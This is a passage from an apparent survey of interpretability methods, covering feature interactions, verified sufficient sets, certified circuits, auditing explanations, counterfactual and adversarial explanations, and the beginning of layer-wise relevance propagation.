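SPEX chooses its masks so that the measurements sort all the terms into 256 groups and give the total of each group. If large terms are rare, many groups contain just one large term, which SPEX then identifies by changing the masks. Changing a chosen set of features in every mask reverses a term's sign if the set includes an odd number of the term's features. Ten such changes are enough to identify a single feature among 1,000 numbered features, because each sign gives one binary digit of the feature's number.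 Interactions of up to five features take about five times as many changes, chosen with an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels.

SPEX repeats this with three different groupings, so terms that share a group in one are likely to be in separate groups in another. Once it has identified a term, it can subtract that term from the other totals, which may leave another term alone in its group. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 1.5 times as many runs as 100. If many interactions are large, the decoding can fail.

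#### Letting trees find the pattern

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also found that when an interaction between several features was large, the same interaction with one feature left out was usually large too. Over 80% of these smaller sets were also among the largest terms. Gradient-boosted trees learn this structure easily because they build combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

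The trees do poorly when the output depends on whether the number of features present is even or odd, because there is only one large interaction and no smaller ones to help the trees find it.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, ProxySHAP. It also trains trees, but it calculates their interactions with a faster exact formula and can then estimate what the trees missed. This correction helps most with fewer than about 30 features. With more features or larger groups of features, the correction becomes so noisy that it can make the result worse.

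| Method | Features tested | Model runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | Up to about 1,000 | About 20,000 for 100 features | Up to 20% better than single-feature scores |
| ProxySPEX | 60 to 512 | About a tenth as many as SPEX for equal accuracy | About 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores |
| ProxySHAP | Over 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 in image–text tests | Lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets |

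The accuracy figures measure different things. Those for SPEX and ProxySPEX compare explanations by their R² on randomly masked inputs. A typical masked input is missing about half its words, so an explanation can have a high R² and still describe the intact text poorly. Thies and colleagues instead compare their estimates with the true interaction values. This tests the calculation better, but it requires either at most 25 features or a model whose structure makes exact values easy to compute. Nobody has the true values for long texts in a large language model.

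In a more practical test, Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B as features and used ProxySPEX to choose which to remove. The pruned models answered history questions more accurately than models pruned using one score per head. Interactions between heads in the same layer were also more important in deeper layers.

### Can people use a list of interactions?

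In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", scores for individual words mark "never" and "fails" as separately positive, while SPEX shows that they work as a pair. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model chose the wrong answer 92% of the time, and SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both uses of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitted to the familiar puzzle. That is plausible, but SPEX only shows which words mattered together.

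Longer lists are harder to use. Sanchez and Yu (2026), the latter a co-author of SPEX, conclude in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that complex interactions between words "remain difficult to interpret for researchers". They also point out a gap in how SPEX was evaluated. SPEX did well at finding the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question, but those people had not marked how the sentences combine. The comparison can therefore show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it described their interaction correctly.

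There are few user studies, and their results are not encouraging. In *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly read a heat map of two interacting features. In *FINCH* (2025), all the participants had considerable experience in machine learning, and all struggled with its display of interaction effects, although three eventually felt they understood it. Both studies tested charts, and a sentence such as "either generator is enough" might be easier to understand. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for more user studies and better ways to communicate interactions, and both are still needed.

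*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) proposes a compromise that divides the features into groups of strongly interacting features and gives each group one score. The two generators would form a single group with a score of 1, which is easy to read and correctly indicates that they shouldn't be judged separately. But the engine's fuel and spark would also form one group with a score of 1, so the reader still needs the sign of the interaction to tell a spare part from an essential one.

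## Sets of features that guarantee an output

A sufficient set is a group of features whose current values guarantee the same output however the other features vary within a stated range. For a classifier, the same output usually means the same predicted class. Sufficient sets can express "either generator is enough" exactly, without any scores. When both generators are on, holding the main generator at 1 keeps the power at 1 whatever the backup does, so {x1} is sufficient, and so is {x2}. For the engine that needs both fuel and a spark, the only sufficient set contains both parts. Sufficient sets can therefore distinguish two machines with identical Shapley values.

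All the features together are always sufficient, so the informative sets are the small ones. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {x2, x3} is minimal, although x1 alone is sufficient.

Whether a set is sufficient also depends on how far the free features can vary. If each generator's supply can fall by at most 0.4, the total never drops below 1.2 and the power stays at 1, so even the empty set is sufficient. If each supply can fall by more than 0.5, one generator has to stay fixed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classic definition lets the free features take any possible value, while later methods such as *VeriX* (2022) allow only changes within a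 small distance of the original input.

### One set out of many

An explanation that reports only {x1} is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the machine needs its main generator. Reporting {x2} as well would prevent this. With more features, the full list can become too long to read. If a machine has 20 generators running and needs any 10 of them, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. When a method returns only one of these sets, the order of its search usually determines which one.

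*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses linear inequalities to describe a region of inputs, instead of fixing features at exact values. For the generators, the inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 1 would cover both minimal sets. The method needs only one query to a verifier, but its running time rises more steeply with network depth.

### Anchors and rules that usually hold

Probabilistic sufficiency requires only that the output rarely changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's Anchors (2018) searches for a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. A rule's precision is how often altered inputs that satisfy it keep the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it.

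The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on random samples, and draws more samples where the ranking is unclear. It selects the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision very probably exceeds a threshold, such as 95%.

The rule Anchors finds depends on how the samples are drawn. If each generator is on in half the samples, independently of the other, the empty rule has a precision of 75%, and Anchors has to add a generator. If each is on in 98% of samples, both are off in only 0.04%, so the empty rule is precise enough and the explanation includes no generator. Sampling can also miss exceptions. If one altered input in 1,000 changes the prediction, 100 samples will contain no such input about 90% of the time.

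Bassan and colleagues found that the sets from Anchors were strictly sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 3% of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 17% of traffic signs (GTSRB). Anchors doesn't promise strict sufficiency, so some failures are expected. But most of the sets failed even though each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs.

### Asking a verifier

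Formal methods replace the samples with a proof. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others call the resulting sets abductive explanations. The standard procedure is:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, along with those already freed.
3. Ask a network verifier whether any allowed change to the free features alters the predicted class.
4. If none does, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
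5. Repeat for the next feature until none is left.

A verifier can often check whether a set of features guarantees an output by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. In a small example by Bassan and colleagues, two inputs stay at 1 and a third can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron gives the fixed inputs weights of 2 and 1 and the varying input a weight of 2, so its output is between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The lowest possible score for class 2 is higher than the highest for class 1, so the network predicts class 2 for every allowed input.

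If the ranges do overlap, they may just be too loose. Many verifiers then split the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU neuron on and one with it off, and compute tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every split. These verifiers also search for an actual input that changes the class.

In the generator example, the procedure frees x1 first and finds that the power can't change. It then tries to free x2 as well, finds the counterexample (0, 0), and returns {x2}. If it starts with x2 instead, it returns {x1}. Testing each generator separately and then freeing both would be a mistake because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, two features can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical".

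One pass is enough to produce a minimal set. Fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, so if the procedure cannot free a feature early on, it cannot free it later, when more of the other features vary.

### How hard the search is

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing kinds of models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about them. For neural networks, even checking whether a single set of features guarantees the output is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

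Finding the smallest set is harder still. It requires deciding whether fixing some set of at most B features keeps the predicted class the same under every allowed change to the others. This combination of "some" and "every" puts the problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ. Under standard assumptions, even an algorithm with an instant verifier would need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

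Interactions between features make it difficult to find a smallest set that guarantees an output. If a network is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, the number of queries needed is at most proportional to the number of features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the full difficulty returns once each function can depend on some fixed number of features, however many features the network has in total.

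The method recovers speed by requiring a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if each function uses a different value for a shared feature. This lets it analyse each function separately, but it can fix features unnecessarily. Suppose a free feature makes two functions output −2 and 3 at one value, and 3 and −2 at the other. Their sum is always 1, so the predicted class doesn't change. Under the stronger guarantee, both functions could output −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the method would fix the feature. The resulting sets may therefore be larger than the true minimum, but in tests on nine benchmarks they were significantly smaller than those from the standard procedure.

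### How large a network

Recent methods reduce the time spent on these queries. Bassan and colleagues merge similar neurons into a smaller network and bound the resulting error, so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. They enlarge the smaller network only when they can't resolve a query with it, which cut computing time by 36% to 56%. Boumazouza and colleagues instead bound the joint effect of many pixels and free them together. On one traffic-sign network, this took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for an earlier method, and the average set was slightly smaller.

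When a verifier times out on a feature, the standard procedure keeps that feature in the explanation, even though it may be irrelevant. The method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) instead labels such features "unknown" and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

| Method | Network | Allowed change | Pixels in the set | Time per image | Proved minimal |
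|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Digits, 1,400 hidden neurons | 0.01 | 204 of 784 after 100 seconds | 2 minutes to finish | Yes, once finished |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Photographs, small residual network | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes | No |
| De Palma and colleagues, standard | Digits, 230,000 activations | 0.25 | 452 of 784 | 4 hours | No |
| De Palma and colleagues, with unknowns | Digits, 230,000 activations | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes | No |

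The last two rows are averages over only three images. In the last row, the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels and left the other 250 or so unresolved. In the standard version it found none, so nobody knows how many of the 452 pixels the set needs. The standard procedure took seven hours per image on a similar network for photographs.

That network has 17 million parameters, and a language model with eight billion is more than 450 times as large. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) says that verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

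### Which inputs should the guarantee cover?

A set that covers more than half of an image is hard to learn anything from. Sets get this large partly because the guarantee has to hold for every allowed input, including images no camera would produce, so a single unrealistic counterexample is enough to keep a pixel in the set.

Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs would shrink the sets, but it can also make them wrong about the model. The indicator lamp that caused errors in generative infilling can cause them here too. In realistic inputs, fixing the lamp's value also fixes the main generator's, so {lamp} counts as sufficient even though the model never uses the lamp. It would not count as sufficient if the guarantee had to hold for all inputs.

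Allowing only small changes avoids the strangest inputs without this problem, but the guarantee then covers only those small changes. A pixel left out of the set may still matter a great deal when it changes by more than 0.01. Gradients have the same weakness, although here the claim is at least proved for the stated range.

Even large sets may have other uses. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) found verified explanations useful for detecting wrong predictions and off-distribution inputs. It leaves the study of whether they are useful to people for future work.

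A more basic objection is that sufficiency depends only on outputs, not on the steps that produce them. Programs A and B return the same power for every setting of the generators, so they have the same sufficient sets whatever range is chosen, although only program B draws on the main generator first.

### Circuits with guarantees

Applying the idea to components brings it closer to the computation. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, with the rest of the network set to zero or to average values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's. They offer two guarantees:

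- **Over inputs:** the outputs agree for every input within a small distance of chosen images, with the other components held at fixed values.
- **Over patches:** the outputs agree on the chosen images whatever activations the other components take, provided that some input in a stated region produces those activations.

To check either one, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

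In tests on four small image models, circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the input region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proved circuits always stayed within it, by construction, and were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. Finding a proved circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes, while sampling took less than a second.

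Minimality is more complicated for circuits than for inputs. Suppose two components copy x1 and their contributions cancel. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. A search that removes one component at a time would stop too early and report both as essential. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has both guarantees, the patches cover at least the same region as the inputs, and any mixture of the possible activations is itself possible.

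Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different. Researchers find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a few different photographs can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues run the search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often each component appears. A component is in the certified circuit if its share of the runs exceeds a threshold τ, and out if its share of absences does. Otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, the decisions for the other components survive any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

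r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example from a run. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

This guarantee covers a range of datasets rather than a range of inputs. It doesn't require the circuit to match the network, so a search that returned the same useless circuit every time would satisfy it. The evidence that certified circuits work better is experimental. They were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones on unfamiliar kinds of images, and used up to 80% fewer components in tests that included GPT-2. Hadad and colleagues' proofs are better evidence of whether a circuit is faithful, but so far they cover only much smaller models.

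### Checking an explanation from outside

A proof is of little help to someone who can't see the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that screens job applicants and gives each one a decision and an explanation. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions there. An auditor collects the decisions and explanations from a random sample of applicants but can't choose new inputs to test. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the explanations are wrong too often within their regions.

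To test an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in its region. Let λ be the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, every auditing method has some combination of model and explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. This holds even for the rules Anchors uses for tables, which give a range for each feature and always predict the same decision. They also give a method that succeeds with about 1/λ cases, so larger regions make auditing possible.

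Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data in d dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that bound is less than a billionth of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can be audited on tabular data with few features. For images, Anchors builds its regions by superimposing parts of other pictures, so the regions contain almost no real photographs.

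Passing such an audit would show only that an explanation agrees with the model's decisions, not that it is trustworthy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor with the weights could run a verifier on each reported set, and a single counterexample would show that the set does not guarantee the output. For now, this works only on networks small enough to verify.

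## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, on which the model gives a different output. A sufficient set, by contrast, lists what keeps the output the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

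### Searching for the nearest change

To explain an output f(x), Wachter and colleagues search for a changed input x′ by solving

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises an output that differs from y′, and d penalises distance from the original input. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

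Suppose the generator function is at (1, 1), the target is 0, and d is the number of generators switched. Leaving both on gives an objective of λ, because the output misses the target by 1. Switching one off gives λ + 1, since the power doesn't change, and switching both off gives 2. When λ exceeds 2, (0, 0) has the lowest objective and is therefore the counterfactual. The explanation is that the machine would have had no power if both generators had been off.

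This explanation needs no linear model. The method runs (0, 0) through the real network, and the power falls to 0, although the gradient at (1, 1) predicts no change. Gradients help with the search when inputs are continuous, but a gradient-based search from (1, 1) would get stuck because the gradient there is zero. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. A poor search can miss the nearest counterfactual, but it can't return a false one, because running the network on x′ shows whether the output changed.

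The choice of distance matters more. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = |x1 − x1′| / MAD1 + … + |xn − xn′| / MADn

This method tends to change only a few features. It was tested on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, admission test score and race. The table gives the change that would raise one student's prediction to the average.

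| Distance | Grade average | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

When the search measures distance by plain squared differences, it tends to change the grade average because grade averages are small numbers. For another student, it produced a grade average of −1.6. The search also had to be restricted by hand to the two values the dataset uses for race, because it otherwise returned values such as −0.3.

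### Adversarial examples

When the input is a photograph, the same search often returns a picture that looks identical to the original. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, an input altered so that the network misclassifies it, usually by a change too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial change is "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

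Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, identifies two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to deceive. In his loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant would have succeeded with €5,000 more salary and one fewer loan. She could also use an adversarial example to trick the system, by claiming two more pets than she has.

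But whether an output is wrong depends on the world as well as the network. The network's output depends on both the salary and the pets, and an engineer would probably learn more from the pets. So an adversarial example can be a faithful explanation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that the smallest change to an image fails to highlight the features that would need to change for a different decision, but changing those pixels did change the decision.

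A better objection is that the altered image may be off-distribution, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it handled the original. Wachter and colleagues suspect that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Freiesleben describes several competing accounts, including one by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial changes exploit patterns in the training data that predict the class but that people don't use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, filtering out these changes makes explanations more convincing but less faithful.

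### Keeping the changed image realistic

Most researchers have responded by requiring x′ to be realistic. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers z and rebuild an image G(z) from it. As *Clarity* (2022) explains, REVISE searches over these numbers instead of over pixels:

minimise over z′: loss(f(G(z′)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z′))

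Every candidate is then an image the autoencoder can produce, which rules out most pixel noise. *Clarity* reports that the results are generally better and less noisy than those of pixel searches, though some are still unrealistic.

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, produce better images. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, which adds noise to a photograph and then removes it, while the classifier's gradients steer each step towards the target class. Another method, ACE, starts with an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it more realistic. According to *FiRe* (2026), ACE's approach makes the changes more meaningful but does little to reduce the large amount of computation DiME needs.

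In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so the smallest realistic change that changes the classifier's answer may depend on a local irregularity. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, but stops only when the original classifier changes its answer.

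### What the generative model adds

The generative model that produces counterfactual images learns which features occur together in its training data, and these correlations can end up in the explanation. Suppose an indicator lamp is always lit when the main generator is running and dark when it is not, and the network being explained responds to the generator but ignores the lamp. The generative model will still switch off the lamp along with the generator. The network's output changes, but the counterfactual does not show that the lamp was irrelevant.

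One can catch this error by switching the lamp back on and running the network again. ACE does something similar when it restores parts of the image to their original pixels. But switching the lamp back on creates an input with the generator off and the lamp on, which is the kind of unrealistic combination the generative model was supposed to prevent.

The opposite error, in which the search misses a feature the classifier uses, is harder to catch. If a classifier relies on a watermark that the generative model cannot draw, the search will never test the effect of removing it and will return some other change that alters the prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that realistic counterfactuals often don't match the classifier's decision logic. Bender and colleagues argue that a crude image that correctly exposes a classifier's reliance on the background is more useful than a beautiful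 one that doesn't.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes using the classifier itself to judge whether a counterfactual is realistic. A classifier's parameters implicitly determine how typical an input is of each class, and the method, ECCCo, looks for inputs that the classifier treats as typical of the target class. The results are therefore realistic only as far as the classifier has learned what real examples look like. Putting the classifier's standard first seems right for faithfulness, because correcting a strange-looking result would hide evidence about the classifier.

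Tests of these methods can also favour the wrong explanations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to be realistic, to keep its new class under small further changes, and to move in roughly the direction that most directly crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for images, so the paper measures how many counterfactuals also change a retrained model's answer.

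This test would reject some correct explanations. When two features always match in the training data, retraining can change which one the model uses. A counterfactual that changes only the feature the original model uses is correct for that model, but it has no effect on a retrained model that uses the other feature, so the test would count it as adversarial. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* found a similar conflict between detecting spurious correlations and the usual check that few attributes of an image change. If a classifier has wrongly learned to use a second attribute, a faithful counterfactual may need to change that attribute.

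### Rewriting one concept in a text

A word can't change by a small amount, so researchers who study text usually change a concept, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. For example, they might rewrite "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" so that the waiter is friendly. The effect of the change is f(x′) − f(x), where x is the original text and x′ is the rewritten text.

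For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to make such edits. Starting with 2,299 reviews, they produced 15,089 texts that vary the food, service, ambiance or noise. They then measured the effects on a language model trained to predict ratings from one to five stars. Changing the service from bad to good raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars on average, but people's ratings by only 0.98. For food, the increases were close, at 1.90 and 1.84.

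CEBaB also tests other explanation methods by comparing the effects they predict with the measured ones. Most did worse than a simple matching method, which finds another real review with the desired combination of concepts and uses the model's output on that review.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), a language model rewrites the text, with instructions to change one concept and hold certain others fixed. On CEBaB, this worked much better than matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. In *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), matching worked better on three new datasets. The table gives the average error in the estimated effects, where 0 is perfect.

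| Method | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The columns cover different models and matching methods, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The reversal probably comes from how each dataset defines the correct counterfactual. In CEBaB, a person edits one aspect of a short review. The LIBERTy texts are over 300 words long, and equations determine how their concepts affect each other. In the job applications, for instance, gender affects education and work experience. To build a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change the gender, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and background details.

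Toker and colleagues suggest that language models benefit on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human edits, while matching benefits on LIBERTy because its candidates come from the same process as the correct answers. LIBERTy's correct answers estimate how the prediction would change if the applicant's gender, and everything that follows from it, had been different. Testing whether the network responds to signs of gender in an application would instead require holding education and experience fixed.

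Gat and colleagues prove that any method that uses only observed data can rank the effects of concepts in the wrong order, while counterfactual methods always rank them correctly if the rewritten texts give the right effect on average. A language model's rewrites may not meet that condition. On LIBERTy, the rewriting method got the order right only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best matching method.

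#### Was it the concept or the wording?

Rewriting a text to change one concept also changes its wording, which can itself change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the swaps gave no good evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

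One proposed control is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When this control was applied to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Clear gender bias remained, however, in a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. The control weakens explanations of single texts, because one changed answer after one rewrite could easily be due to the wording.

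Rewrites can also change too little or too much. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that if a researcher deletes a person's race from a text, the model may still infer it from the name, and recommends replacing the race with another instead. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model check that each rewrite changed the intended concept and left the others alone. This check catches obvious failures but relies on the checking model to recognise the concepts correctly.

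#### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A user could ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this with seven models on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so they could run the model on every combination of feature values and find the true nearest counterfactual.

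The models' suggestions usually worked but were far too large. Suggestions from OpenAI's o3 always changed its prediction, but on heart disease they were larger than necessary by half the full range of the data, on average. When the researchers asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' suggestions were often too small. On income, the share that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the models.

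These models are now more than a year old. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so there is little reason to assume, without testing, that newer models do better. Anyone who can run a model can easily test it by trying its suggestion in a fresh conversation.

### From a changed output to a reason

Using a counterfactual to explain an output takes an argument:

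1. The network gives output y on x, and output y′ on x′, which differs from x only in certain features.
2. So if those features had been different in this way, the output would have been y′.
3. So those features are the reason the output was y.

Step 2 holds if the network always gives the same output for the same input. Step 3 draws on the philosopher David Lewis. As Freiesleben explains, Lewis held that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. This is a reasonable idea of a cause, but an explanation that relies on it can mislead in three ways.

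**Several features may change together.** Suppose a machine needs only one of its two generators, so x′ has to switch off both to stop it. A reader could wrongly conclude that the machine needs both. If no smaller change stops the machine, the reader can infer that either generator is enough. But a search that settles for a good enough answer may include changes that make no difference, and checking for these takes extra runs with some of the changes undone.

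**One input can have many counterfactuals.** An engine that needs fuel and a spark stops if it loses either, so there are two equally close counterfactuals. Reporting only the one about fuel would suggest that the spark didn't matter. With generators that can run at any level, there are infinitely many ways to halve the machine's power, including (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). These three are equally far from (1, 1) if distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

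Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and Bender and colleagues block each new search from repeating earlier changes. A short list can still leave out an important factor. In the law school example, the final counterfactuals changed the race of both black students but of none of the three white students, although the same network made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues point out that while a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

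**Counterfactuals don't show how a model computes its output.** Programs A and B compute the machine's power by different steps but always give the same output, so they have the same counterfactuals. To tell them apart, we have to examine their internal computations, for example by patching activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Contesting and changing decisions

Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that most people affected by a decision have no use for the steps that produced it. Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that none of these purposes requires explaining the system's internal logic, and that a description of millions of parameters would help nobody.

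The credit example supports the use of counterfactual explanations. The notice based on Shapley values listed only missed payments and recent inquiries. It omitted the short credit history and heavy use of credit that jointly raised the applicant's risk score. Suppose the lender approves scores below 6 and the applicant's score is 9.5. Correcting either the credit history or the heavy use would lower the score to 5.5, while correcting missed payments or inquiries alone would leave it at 6.5 or 7. Counterfactuals would therefore show the applicant the two factors the notice omitted, and if the record of either was wrong, the applicant would know to challenge it.

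Counterfactuals also work when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, because they can change both at once. To contest a decision, then, an applicant mostly needs to know how it depends on the facts, provided that the list of counterfactuals includes every small change that would have changed the decision.

Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice about the future. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent, which makes sense for finding errors in a record, since one wrong entry need not affect another. But an applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also lose years of service with an employer, and the lender may count that against the new application. The nearest change may also be impossible, such as being ten years older. Even a feasible change helps only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

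## Decomposing an output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only the run that produced the output, whereas counterfactual and removal methods run the network on changed inputs. LRP works backwards from the output through the activations, splitting each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it, until it has divided the whole output among the input features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

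### Splitting each neuron's score

Let ai be the activation of neuron i, wij the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and Rj the score, or relevance, of neuron j. The basic rule is

Ri = sum over j of (ai·wij / zj) · Rj

where zj is neuron j's weighted sum, including its bias. The procedure is:

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the output, f(x).
2. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, ai·wij.
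3. Add up the shares that each neuron in the layer below receives.
4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the input.

The neuron from the introduction has inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1, so the contributions are 6 and −1, which sum to 5. If the neuron's relevance is 10, the inputs get 6/5 and −1/5 of it, or 12 and −2. These add up to 10, so the step conserves relevance. The bias counts as an extra input that is always 1, and it keeps its share. Programs usually add a small constant ε to the denominator because the shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel.

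Many other rules also conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. For example, a rule could split the 10 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, giving 8.6 and 1.4. The scores still add up to 10, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the sum.

A common modification, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

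Ri = sum over j of (α · positive part of ai·wij / Pj − β · negative part of ai·wij / Nj) · Rj

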